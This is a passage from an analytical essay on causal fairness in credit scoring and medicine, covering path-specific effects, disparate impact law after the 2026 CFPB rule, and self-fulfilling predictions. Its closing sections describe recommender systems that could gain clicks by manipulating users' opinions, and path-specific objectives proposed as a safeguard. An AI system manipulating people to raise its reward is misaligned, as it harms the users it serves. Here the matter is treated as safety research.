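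These calculations assume that a person's deviations would be the same in either group. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, concluded that counterfactual fairness adds little to the simpler requirement of equal score distributions. Silva, who helped introduce counterfactual fairness, replies that the two coincide only under strong causal assumptions. For example, a lender could subtract each group's average from its members' features and divide by the group's spread. If the features follow bell curves, the results have the same distribution in both groups. But a person who ranks high within group 1 might have ranked low within group 0, so changing their group would change their score.

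As Silva acknowledges, no experiment can show whether the deviations would carry over, because no one can be observed in both groups. Cross-world independence in mediation analysis has the same problem. Counterfactual fairness is therefore a claim about a model of the world, and the lender has to defend that model on grounds other than data.

The choice of comparison also raises a moral problem. *Disparate Causes, pt. II* gives the hypothetical example of Jamal, a Black job applicant with a grade average of 3.7 from a mostly Black high school. His white counterpart could be Greg from the same school with a 3.7, or with a 3.9 if adjusted for the racial gap at that school. It could also be Greg from a mostly white school nearby with a 3.82, adjusted for the national gap. These gaps are all facts, so facts alone do not determine which comparison is fair. A lender with branches in both example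 cities would face the same choice, since group shifts neighbourhood disadvantage by 2 points in one city and 1 point in the other.

### What closing a path costs

Removing a cause of default from a score normally makes the score less accurate. Plečko and Bareinboim measure this with the *path-specific excess loss*, the increase in a model's average error when it has to remove the effect along a path. They compare the best predictor that removes the effects along a given set of paths with the best predictor that also removes the effect along one more. They then divide the reduction in the gap between the groups by the excess loss, which gives the fairness gained per unit of accuracy lost.

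The table below applies the measure to the lending example. The errors are average squared errors in predicted risk, above the unavoidable error from noise in default. The models are linear, as in Plečko and Bareinboim's example. In the "dropped" column, a closed feature gets no weight and the weight on the other feature stays at its true effect. In the "corrected" column, the feature is kept but the part due to group is subtracted, as in the sceptic's correction.

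| Path closed | Excess error, feature dropped | Excess error, feature corrected | Remaining gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Neighbourhood | 18 | 9 | 2 |
| Savings | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Both | 28 | 16 | 0 |

Dropping zip code to close the neighbourhood path loses twice as much predictive accuracy as correcting the feature. The extra loss comes from discarding differences between members of the same group, which the argument from segregation does not justify. But only a lender that records applicants' group membership can make the correction.

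The accuracy lost by closing a path also depends on the order in which the paths are closed. When the features are dropped, closing the neighbourhood path lowers accuracy by 18 if it is closed first and by 24 if the savings path is already closed. Plečko and Bareinboim average over all orders, which gives a loss of 21 for neighbourhood and 7 for savings. Closing the neighbourhood path removes 6 points of the gap and closing the savings path removes 2, so the ratio of gap removed to accuracy lost is 2/7 for both. An analyst with only this ratio would have no reason to close one path before the other, although someone who objects to the effects of segregation would start with neighbourhood.

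Plečko and Bareinboim also applied the measure to salaries in 2018 US census data, with gender as the protected attribute. Removing the indirect effect, which passes through factors such as family status, education and work, reduced accuracy the most. Removing the direct effect gave the best ratio. They conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension.

That conclusion takes the recorded outcome as the standard of accuracy. If employers underpaid women, a model that predicts fair salaries will make larger errors on the existing ones, but this hardly matters to anyone who wants to set salaries fairly. A default is a more convincing standard, because someone lost money. Even so, how much accuracy a fairer model loses varies with the problem. Kashyap and colleagues compared several ways of making clinical models fairer in four medical cases, and none gave the best balance of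 accuracy and causal fairness in all of them.

### Who decides which paths are acceptable

The lending equations don't determine whether neighbourhood is a resolving variable, a proxy or neither. Two people can agree on every number in the equations and still disagree about whether neighbourhood is an acceptable basis for lending. Silva calls the choice of protected attributes a value judgement too.

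Plečko and Bareinboim write that social consensus and legal requirements usually determine which paths are acceptable. Some recent technical work also leaves the decision to a policy-maker. In *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, Wasif, Reddy and colleagues (2026) developed a method for institutions, such as a bank, an employer and a credit bureau, that train a model together. The method helps find features that seem to respond to the protected attribute, but people must then sort these into permitted mediators and impermissible proxies. Wasif and colleagues say their contribution is to enforce a declared policy, not to decide it.

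If nobody declares a policy, whoever builds the model makes the decision. That would often be the lender, which knows its business but profits from treating every accurate feature as acceptable. Legislatures, courts and regulators have a better claim to settle the question for everyone, though their rules may be too general to cover each of a model's features. People in the affected areas also have a claim to be heard, because they are harmed if the lender's judgement is wrong. At a minimum, a lender could publish its labels and the reasons for them, so that others can object.

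The Phenomenal World essay makes a deeper criticism, that people seem to begin with a judgement that an outcome is unjust and then label the paths so that the analysis agrees with it. If the resulting decisions still look wrong, they change the labels. The causal analysis would then add nothing to the original judgement.

This criticism seems partly right. Causal analysis cannot supply the moral premise, but it can show that someone's judgements are inconsistent. For example, a regulator might object to the effects of segregation and also think that deleting addresses removes those effects. Tracing much of the remaining gap to shopping habits would show that it does not.

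### Is neighbourhood an effect of race or part of it?

The analysis so far has treated group as a variable that comes before neighbourhood and affects it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject this assumption for social categories such as sex and race, arguing that many supposed effects of these categories are part of what the categories are.

Their main analogy is religion. If papal infallibility is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, an individual Catholic can reject the doctrine, but the Church could not abandon it without changing what it means to be Catholic. It would therefore be a mistake to draw a causal arrow from "Catholic" to "papal infallibility" and ask what effect Catholicism has when the doctrine is removed. The relation is *constitutive* rather than causal, as it is between a water molecule and its hydrogen atoms.

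Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think sex in the Berkeley case violates autonomy (they call it *modularity*), the assumption that one equation can change without the others. Part of what it means to be a woman in our society is that people associate mathematics with men and fewer women apply to study it. Without this pattern, sex would mean something different, so we have no reason to expect its "direct effect" on admissions to stay the same.

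They support this with an example about earlobes. A committee that rejected people for having attached earlobes would be acting irrationally and perhaps unkindly, but it would not be discriminating in the usual sense. It would be if society also steered people with attached earlobes into certain careers and treated them as inferior. On this view, discrimination by sex or race is distinctively wrong because of the network of social relations that causal graphs present as separate effects.

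Hu and Kohler-Hausmann mention neighbourhoods only briefly, but their argument extends to them. If living in segregated areas is part of what it is to be Black in an American city, the equation Z = 2A + noise does not describe an effect of race, and the figure of 6 points through neighbourhood has no clear meaning. Using neighbourhood would then come closer to using race itself, which would not help the lender. It would not prove that the lender acts wrongly, though, since Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that acting on a constitutive feature is not always wrongful.

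A common reply is to treat *perceived* race as the cause. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention studies that change the name on a job application or hide a person's appearance from the decision-maker. Such changes are easy to define and make, and they do not require imagining a person of a different race with an otherwise identical life. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, describe this as the predominant view in causal inference and examine what exactly a decision-maker perceives.

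The reply works well for some questions, such as whether a loan officer treats the same file differently under another name, but it is much less useful for zip code. Changing the name on an application does not change where the applicant lives, so the experiment can detect only a direct effect of perceived race on the decision. The full-records model never receives a name or a group, so the experiment would show no effect, even though the 6 points through neighbourhood would remain.

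To reach those points, the perception has to occur earlier, for instance when a landlord decides whether to accept a tenant. Silva replies similarly to the objection that race is too complex to be a cause. Some aspects of race could have effects even if no single intervention could change every aspect. A landlord's refusal happens before the family moves elsewhere and is distinct from the move, so it can be an ordinary cause of where they live. Researchers can then ask how much neighbourhood disadvantage would remain if landlords had not discriminated, without deciding what race is.

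This narrower question probably avoids the objection, but the answer would cover only identified acts of discrimination. It would also leave open whether the lender should correct for those acts alone or for the whole difference in neighbourhoods between the groups.

### Would everyone reject a causally fair policy?

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a different objection, about the consequences of causal fairness rules. They consider a college that can admit a fixed share of its applicants. Its stakeholders all want more of the admitted students to graduate, but they may disagree about how much it matters, if at all, to admit more students from a disadvantaged group. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if the college could adopt another one that every such stakeholder strictly prefers.

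"Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences" proves that, for almost every distribution of applicants meeting some technical conditions, any policy that satisfies counterfactual or path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. The same holds for two other causal rules, which concern what would happen to applicants if a college admitted or rejected them. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, every causal rule tested led to fewer graduates and fewer students from the disadvantaged group than some available alternative.

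In this simulation, counterfactual fairness forces the college to run a lottery. The proof is short:

1. Take the applicants with the highest chance of admission under the policy.
2. Counterfactual fairness requires this chance to equal the average chance of the people they might have been in the other group.
3. If those people could have had any test score, the average can equal the maximum only if everyone in the other group has the maximum chance.
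4. The same comparison in reverse gives everyone in the original group that chance too.

Adding the applicants' ages, if race does not affect age, would allow the college to select by age but still not by test score.

In this result, "every stakeholder" means only people who agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group. This excludes anyone who thinks fair treatment matters for its own sake, apart from its effects on graduation and diversity, including some of the people most likely to support a causal fairness rule. In the lending case, it would exclude someone who wants lenders to ignore neighbourhood, because that person would rank two members of group 1 by savings alone, while the lender would rank them by expected risk.

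The technical conditions also matter, and the original lending example violates them. In that example, each applicant's expected risk would be exactly 8 points higher if they were in group 1 rather than group 0. A policy that refuses group 0 applicants above 18 points and group 1 applicants above 26 is therefore counterfactually fair, and it is not a lottery. A lender with a fixed number of loans would choose this policy if it valued lending to a member of group 1 as much as an 8-point reduction in risk, so at least one stakeholder in the class would not reject it.

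Nilforoshan and colleagues recognise this exception but expect it to be rare, because race probably affects different people's test scores by different amounts. The same seems true of neighbourhoods. But Silva says no experiment can reveal whether the shift is the same for everyone, so a lender could know everything observable about its applicants and still not know whether counterfactual fairness requires a lottery.

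Silva's account does not address the theorem directly, but it also suggests a way to limit the damage. He treats counterfactual fairness as a constraint on predictions and lets decisions take other things into account. A bank could use an ordinary risk estimate to filter out extreme cases, then rank the remaining applicants by a counterfactually fair score. Nilforoshan and colleagues apply the rules to decisions, so their theorem does not cover a policy where only the prediction has to be fair. However, the final decisions under such a policy might depend on group in the way the rule was supposed to prevent.

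*Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) accepts that, under weak conditions, a counterfactually fair policy must ignore everything the protected attribute affects, so it proposes judging the fairness of the decision-maker's aims instead of constraining the policy. Nilforoshan and colleagues also prefer to state aims openly and choose the policy with the best expected results. Under this approach, the lender would decide how much extra risk to accept in order to lend more to people from segregated neighbourhoods.

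## Where the law separates a proxy from a business reason

Legislatures and courts have already settled part of how a lender may use neighbourhood, mostly through rules older than machine learning. US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, regardless of intent.

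The Supreme Court first accepted disparate impact claims in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma and aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black than White applicants, and the company could not show that they had much to do with job performance.

A disparate impact case usually has three stages. The plaintiff first shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The defendant can then show *business necessity*, meaning that the practice meets a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a *less discriminatory alternative*, another practice that would meet the need about as well with less disparity.

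| Legal concept | The question in causal terms |
|---|---|
| Disparate treatment | Would the decision, or the lender's choice of criteria, have been different but for the protected attribute? |
| Disparate impact | How much would the gap between the groups shrink if the lender dropped the practice? |
| Business necessity | Does the practice help to predict, or bring about, what the business legitimately needs? |
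| Less discriminatory alternative | What would happen to the gap, and to the business, under a different practice? |

Showing that a feature predicts the outcome is often enough to establish business necessity. For example, the official commentary on US credit rules requires lenders that use age in a scoring model to check regularly that the model still predicts risk, but not to show that its features cause default. Shopping habits might therefore count as a business reason for the lender without addresses, even though they don't affect repayment.

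That lender could drop shopping habits and refit its formula to savings alone. The gap in average scores would fall from 5.4 points to 3.5, but the average squared error beyond the unavoidable part would rise from 12.9 to 15.8. The lender could instead record addresses, which would remove the excess error but widen the gap to 8 points. Neither option is clearly a less discriminatory alternative.

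The lender with biased default records has an easier choice, because retraining its model on actual defaults would reduce the gap from 9.4 points to 8 and improve the predictions.

### The credit rule of April 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements the Act, had provided for disparate impact claims since 1977 under the name "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency now responsible for the regulation, removed the test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The rule appeared in April and took effect on 21 July.

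Under the new comment 6(a)-2, the Act applies to a neutral criterion only if it is a proxy for a protected characteristic, "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of that characteristic. A plaintiff therefore has to prove both that the criterion works as a proxy and that whoever designed or applied it intended to discriminate.

Nobody at the lender without addresses chose shopping habits because of their link with group. The fitting procedure gave them a weight of 2.57 because this reduced the error. The result is proxy discrimination as Prince and Schwarcz define it, but the lender is probably not liable under comment 6(a)-2.

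Suppose the lender's staff then add group membership to the data as a check, see the weight on shopping habits drop to zero, and keep the model anyway. They are knowingly applying a proxy. In a 1979 constitutional case, Personnel Administrator v. Feeney, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy at least partly because of its adverse effects on a group, and not merely in spite of them. A lender that kept shopping habits only for their accuracy would have no discriminatory purpose under that test, even if it knew that the accuracy came from their link to group membership. Courts could interpret the new comment more broadly. The CFPB left them to decide what evidence is enough to begin a discrimination case.

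If the lender without addresses recorded group membership, its best formula would be 30 + 6A − 2S, and its excess error would fall from 12.9 to 9. Using that formula would be disparate treatment, because the commentary allows no protected characteristic except age as a variable in a scoring model. Oddly, the formula with shopping habits, which recovers part of the same information less accurately, is lawful under the new rule unless someone intended the discrimination.

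The ban on using group also rules out some remedies. The sceptic's corrected score, 33 + 3(Z − 2A) − 2S, is 6 points lower for a member of group 1 than for a member of group 0 with the same neighbourhood and savings. A lender that used it to undo the effects of segregation would treat those two applicants differently because of their group. A correction that uses group data only during fitting, such as replacing savings with S + 0.5Z, avoids this particular problem.

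### The bureau's reasons and the critics' replies

The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the credit statute. The Supreme Court has relied heavily on phrases about consequences when allowing disparate impact claims under other laws, such as "otherwise make unavailable" in the Fair Housing Act. The CFPB finds no such phrase in the credit statute. The old regulation relied on congressional reports, which the CFPB considers too weak to outweigh the text.

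The CFPB also worries that lenders who fear disparate impact claims will avoid policies that would expand access to credit, or will adjust their results by race, which might violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It says disparate impact liability could also burden the developers and users of AI models.

In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, disputes this reading. It points out that the Act's phrase "on the basis of" also appears in Griggs, and that a Senate report on the 1976 version of the Act referred to the Griggs approach. Other critics note that courts setting punitive damages under the Act must consider how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replies that intention comes in degrees.

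The precedent hardest to reconcile with the CFPB's position is a 2015 Supreme Court ruling on the section of the Fair Housing Act that covers home loans. The section forbids discrimination "because of race" and has no phrase about consequences, but the Court held that it allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB distinguishes the ruling by pointing to an exemption in the same section for property appraisers who consider factors other than protected characteristics. The Court had reasoned that an appraiser who considers a neighbourhood's schools is not acting because of race, so the exemption would be pointless unless the section also covered disparate impact. The credit statute has no comparable exemption.

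This distinction is weaker than it looks. The CFPB acknowledges in a footnote that Congress added the exemption long after it enacted the section. Elsewhere in the rule, the agency refuses to infer the meaning of the credit statute from what later Congresses assumed. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute allows disparate impact claims. Two appeals courts have accepted such claims with little analysis of the text, though the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more have assumed, without deciding, that the claims are possible.

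Critics also argue that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decisions. The CFPB answers that proxies and pretexts for discrimination remain unlawful, but this does not cover a proxy that an algorithm found without being directed to. For those proxies, the CFPB says Congress chose not to impose liability. The strength of that argument depends on the agency's reading of the statute.

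### What still applies in the United States

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington, D.C. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed the second on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC is among their lawyers. Both cases appear to be pending.

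In the meantime, borrowers can still ask a court to accept a disparate impact claim under the credit statute itself. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that courts need not defer to the CFPB's interpretation.

For home loans, the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims. In the 2015 case, the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to identify a policy that causes the disparity, so that defendants would not be liable for disparities they did not create. A mortgage lender could argue that segregation created the gap in risk and that its model only measures that gap. A plaintiff could reply that the lender's use of neighbourhood still creates the gap in lending. The plaintiff seems to have the better argument at the first stage, since the lender can change its own policy, and the accuracy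 of the risk estimate is part of the later question of business necessity.

The federal housing department, HUD (2026), has proposed removing its regulations on discriminatory effects (disparate impact) and leaving the matter to the courts. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* predicts that the protections will survive but become harder to enforce. The transportation and education departments already withdrew their disparate impact rules in June and July 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026; ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

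In employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers disparate impact, and Congress wrote the burdens of proof into the statute in 1991. An agency cannot remove them by changing a regulation. It can stop enforcing them, but workers can still sue. DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission stopped investigating cases based only on disparate impact at the end of September 2025.

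State law now matters more for loans unrelated to housing. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may violate state law. New Jersey's rules cover lending criteria such as credit history and income thresholds. According to Mondaq's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules*, a practice that serves a legitimate interest can still violate the rules if a less discriminatory alternative would achieve the same aim.

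The Texas AI statute, by contrast, requires an intent to discriminate, and the National Law Review notes that a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove that intent. A model with an unintended proxy could therefore be open to challenge in New Jersey but not under the Texas AI statute.

In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including New York, California and Illinois, jointly issued the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, published by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. They maintain that federal agencies cannot rewrite statutes through rules or memoranda, and that protections against unjustified disparate impact remain enforceable, including for people seeking loans. The guidance creates no new obligations, but lenders can expect these states to keep enforcing the existing ones.

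### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law calls the corresponding concept *indirect discrimination*. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral criterion or practice that puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage is unlawful unless it is objectively justified, meaning that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The claimant does not have to prove intent. The directive covers services offered to the public as well as employment.

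In the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, an electricity company installed meters at a height of six or seven metres in a mostly Roma district, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering and illegal connections. In 2015, in CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria, the EU's Court of Justice held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons related to ethnic origin, and that otherwise it could still be indirect discrimination.

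The court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim. It told the Bulgarian court to check whether other measures would work equally well. Even if none would, the Bulgarian court had to decide whether the harm to residents was out of proportion to the aim. The residents could not easily read their meters, and the practice stigmatised a whole district for what some people there had done.

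This last check goes beyond the US search for a less discriminatory alternative. A lender with full records could show that neighbourhood causes default and that no other model predicts as accurately. In Europe, it might still have to show that the model's gain in accuracy justifies adding 6 points to the average score of a disadvantaged ethnic group.

### What evidence each test needs

Intent is the hardest element to establish from a model. Adding group membership to the data can show that shopping habits work as a proxy, but not why someone allowed them. Emails, design documents and records of rejected alternatives are better evidence of intent. A technical test can still undermine a lender's stated reason. With full records, the best formula gives shopping habits no weight, so the lender could not justify including them on grounds of accuracy.

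Measuring disparate impact requires data on group membership. Mortgage lenders generally have to ask applicants about race, but Regulation B bars most other consumer lenders from asking. Those lenders often estimate race instead, with the errors that Sharma describes. Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep using these estimates to check their compliance, but the agency declined to add this to the regulation.

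Even with perfect data, the impact of a single feature depends on what would replace it. Removing only the shopping term from the formula that omits addresses narrows the gap by 2.6 points. If the lender also refits the formula, the weight on savings increases and the gap narrows by only 1.9 points. A plaintiff who claims that shopping habits cause the disparity therefore has to specify which alternative formula they are using for comparison.

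Testing a model on new borrowers can provide evidence of business necessity, provided the recorded outcome is reliable. If staff send group 1 to debt collectors more readily, a biased model would look necessary because it accurately predicts the recorded defaults. The court would then need a separate measure of repayment, such as missed payments. Neither legal test by itself requires a mediation analysis. But one could help a lender defend neighbourhood as a cause of default, or help a European court weigh how much of the burden comes from segregation. Either would have to rely on the analysis's assumptions about unrecorded causes.

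Developers can search for less discriminatory alternatives by training many models and comparing their errors and gaps. If the search finds none, one may still exist, because the lender could always collect other data. The search also does not determine how much accuracy a lender must give up. Under the old Regulation B, a lender could keep a practice if means with a less disparate impact could not reasonably meet its need "as well". A court would have had to decide whether a model with an excess error of 15.8 meets that need as well as one with 12.9.

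## Accurate features that are dangerous to act on

Even if neighbourhood predicts default accurately enough to satisfy a court, a lender that acts on the predictions may change the process that links neighbourhood to default.

A feature is accurate but dangerous to act on when

- its link to the outcome is real, so a model that uses it predicts well,
- acting on the prediction changes the path behind that link, or gives a system something to gain by changing it, and
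- someone is worse off as a result.

Acting on an accurate feature can be dangerous in at least three ways. The feature's link to the outcome may depend on a treatment that the decision would remove. The decision may worsen the conditions that led to the prediction, so that later predictions come true. Or a system may earn more reward by controlling a mediator, as when a recommender makes its users' tastes more predictable.

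### The asthma patients who survived pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method, which produced readable rules, learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern was real because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

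The project's doctors provided the explanation. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they also thought people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and get to care faster. No one could have learned the role of intensive care from the data, because the 46 features covered the patients' history, examination, laboratory results and X-rays, but not their treatment.

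Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that patients without asthma stay at home and 10% of them die. Patients with asthma all go to intensive care and 5% die, but 20% would die at home. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the total effect of asthma is to lower mortality by 5 percentage points, while its controlled direct effect, with everyone at home, is to raise mortality by 10 points. If a hospital sent asthma patients home because of their 5% risk, their death rate would rise from 5% to 20%.

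The model correctly estimates the risk of death for patients with asthma, but the hospital needs to know what their risk would be if it sent them home. More records of the same kind would not help, since they contain no asthma patients who stayed at home.

On one of the project's datasets, neural networks were much more accurate than logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. The project still chose logistic regression for use on patients. The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern, but the developers could correct its weight on asthma by hand. They could also have repaired the neural networks, for instance by retraining them without asthma patients, but they could not tell what other similar patterns the networks had learned.

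Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate model that graphs each feature's contribution. They used data from 14,199 patients in the original project, about 11% of whom had died. The asthma pattern reappeared, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. A readable model makes such patterns easier to find, but someone still has to notice that they are odd. Doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous, but they might not have questioned a feature they had no expectations about.

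### How refusals can widen the neighbourhood gap

If a hospital sent asthma patients home, the model's predictions for them would soon be wrong, and anyone monitoring its accuracy could notice the errors, but only after some patients had died. In other cases the predictions stay accurate while the harm continues.

In the lending example, the groups' average neighbourhood disadvantage differs by 2 points. Suppose this gap would shrink to 80% of its size each year if lenders ignored neighbourhood. Suppose also that refusing credit on the neighbourhood part of the score, 3Z, leaves an area with fewer businesses and repairs, which adds 0.1 times that part to the next year's disadvantage. Then

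next year's gap = 0.8 × gap + 0.1 × 3 × gap = 1.1 × gap

| Year | Neighbourhood gap, lenders ignore Z | Neighbourhood gap, lenders act on 3Z | Risk gap, lenders ignore Z | Risk gap, lenders act on 3Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 6.8 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 2.42 | 5.84 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 5.19 | 2.64 | 17.56 |

The model remains accurate throughout. Lending has changed how neighbourhoods develop, but the equation for default has not changed, so a lender that retrains its model every year will get the same formula, 30 + 3Z − 2S, every time. The formula would also pass an invariance test that compared the years.

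This weakens the argument that lenders may price real risk, because lenders created part of that risk by using neighbourhood. By year 2, the gap in risk is 3.42 points larger than it would have been if they had ignored it.

The gap's growth rate depends on the weight lenders give to neighbourhood. With a weight of w, the gap is multiplied each year by 0.8 + 0.1w, so it grows only if w is above 2. In the first year, lowering the weight from 3 to 2 (and adjusting the constant) would add 2 to the model's average squared error, while dropping neighbourhood altogether would add 18. A lender could therefore stop the gap from growing while losing fairly little accuracy, although the gap would not close.

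These figures are all invented. If refusals did less harm, the gap would shrink, but more slowly than if lenders ignored neighbourhood. The harm also depends on how much of the market uses the score, because many lenders with similar models might change a neighbourhood, while one small lender hardly can. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of research on predictions that influence what they predict, discusses this influence as *performative power*.

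Ordinary training treats the data distribution as fixed. In *performative prediction*, deploying a model shifts the distribution, so developers may have to refit the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a navigation app whose predicted fastest route becomes congested when many drivers take it. Loan applicants can also shift the data by changing their own features.

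The navigation app's prediction makes itself wrong, while the lender's comes true. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions influence the data, but also shows that these predictions are often undesirable. Accuracy after deployment is therefore poor evidence that a model is doing good.

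### When better predictions mean worse outcomes

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) study this problem in medicine in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They call a model *harmful* if some group of patients does worse after its deployment than before. They call it *self-fulfilling* if its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients, stays the same or rises after deployment.

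The main example is a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give fewer patients palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre reserves the therapy for patients whom a model expects to survive for at least six months. The model bases its predictions on tumour growth, since patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws the treatment from the patients it would help most.

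With equal numbers of patients in the two groups and invented survival rates, the results might be

| Policy | Survival, slow-growing tumours | Survival, fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

Overall survival falls from 50% to 40%, while the model appears to improve. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations in which using a harmful model raised its AUC by more than 0.1, without extreme treatment effects.

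They then work out what a change in AUC implies in a simple setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors treated either everyone or no one before the model was deployed.

| Whom doctors now treat | Whom they treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
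| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

A hospital that withdrew every model whose AUC fell would therefore sometimes withdraw a beneficial one. The table does not cover the asthma case, because doctors there already treated patients with asthma differently from those without it.

Another common check is *calibration*, which compares predicted and actual rates. For example, about 40% of patients with a predicted survival chance of 40% should survive. This check would expose the problem at the cancer centre, where only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours now survive. But if the centre retrained the model on the new records, the model would predict 20% and be calibrated again.

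Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changes no treatment decisions, or changes them only where treatment does not affect the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which seems too strong when treatment has side effects. In the invented figures, radiotherapy does not improve survival for patients with slow-growing tumours. Withdrawing it from only these patients would leave the model calibrated and spare half of all patients a burdensome treatment.

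Self-fulfilling predictions also make it harder to learn from experience. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model used to deny a scarce life-support treatment to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. If this excludes stem-cell transplant recipients, their survival may get worse. If the treatment later improves, nobody will notice that it could now save them. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a prediction can prevent learning even when it does not change the outcome. A patient who dies after doctors withdraw treatment might have died anyway, but the death seems to confirm that treatment was futile.

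As a partial remedy, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. But those patients may be unusual, since their doctors presumably had some reason to continue treatment.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers. A lender could do the same with its branches, although damage to a neighbourhood might take years to appear. They also recommend models that predict the outcome under each treatment. Building such models requires either large trials or records with no hidden confounders.

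### Systems that gain by controlling a mediator

The lender's model worsens neighbourhoods only as a side effect. It is trained to predict past defaults accurately, so changing future defaults does not increase its reward. But a system that learns from the consequences of its own actions can increase its reward by changing people.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, consider a recommender that chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence what the user clicks on. The recommender might get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, if emotional users are easier to predict.

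Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* to describe this. Suppose the system could choose how its decision affects the mediator M, while its other effects stayed as they were. It has an instrumental control incentive on M if this choice would change its expected reward. In symbols, for some decision d and every optimal policy,

E[U(M(d))] ≠ E[U]

where U is the reward under the policy and U(M(d)) is the reward if only the mediator responded as though the decision had been d. This difference is the natural indirect effect of the decision on the reward through M.

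A causal graph can rule out such an incentive. If no path runs from the decision through the mediator to the reward, the system cannot gain by controlling the mediator. If there is a path, the equations determine whether an incentive exists and how strong it is. For example, a recommender would have no incentive to change opinions if doing so didn't affect clicks. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes incentives, which concern what would benefit an optimal policy, from intentions, which concern an agent's actual reasons for choosing its policy.

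One solution is to remove the path from opinions to reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The recommender would then get no reward for changing the user's opinions, but would still get one for finding posts the user already likes. This works only if the separate model captures the original preferences and not the effects of earlier recommendations.

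### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this solution. They call part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm, as with a person's political beliefs. Designers may be unable to say which beliefs a recommender should encourage, but they can try to ensure that it has no incentive to change any of them.

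A *path-specific objective* rewards an action only for effects that do not pass through the delicate variable:

1. The designers draw a causal graph and decide which variables are delicate.
2. They choose a default action or policy, such as recommending posts at random.
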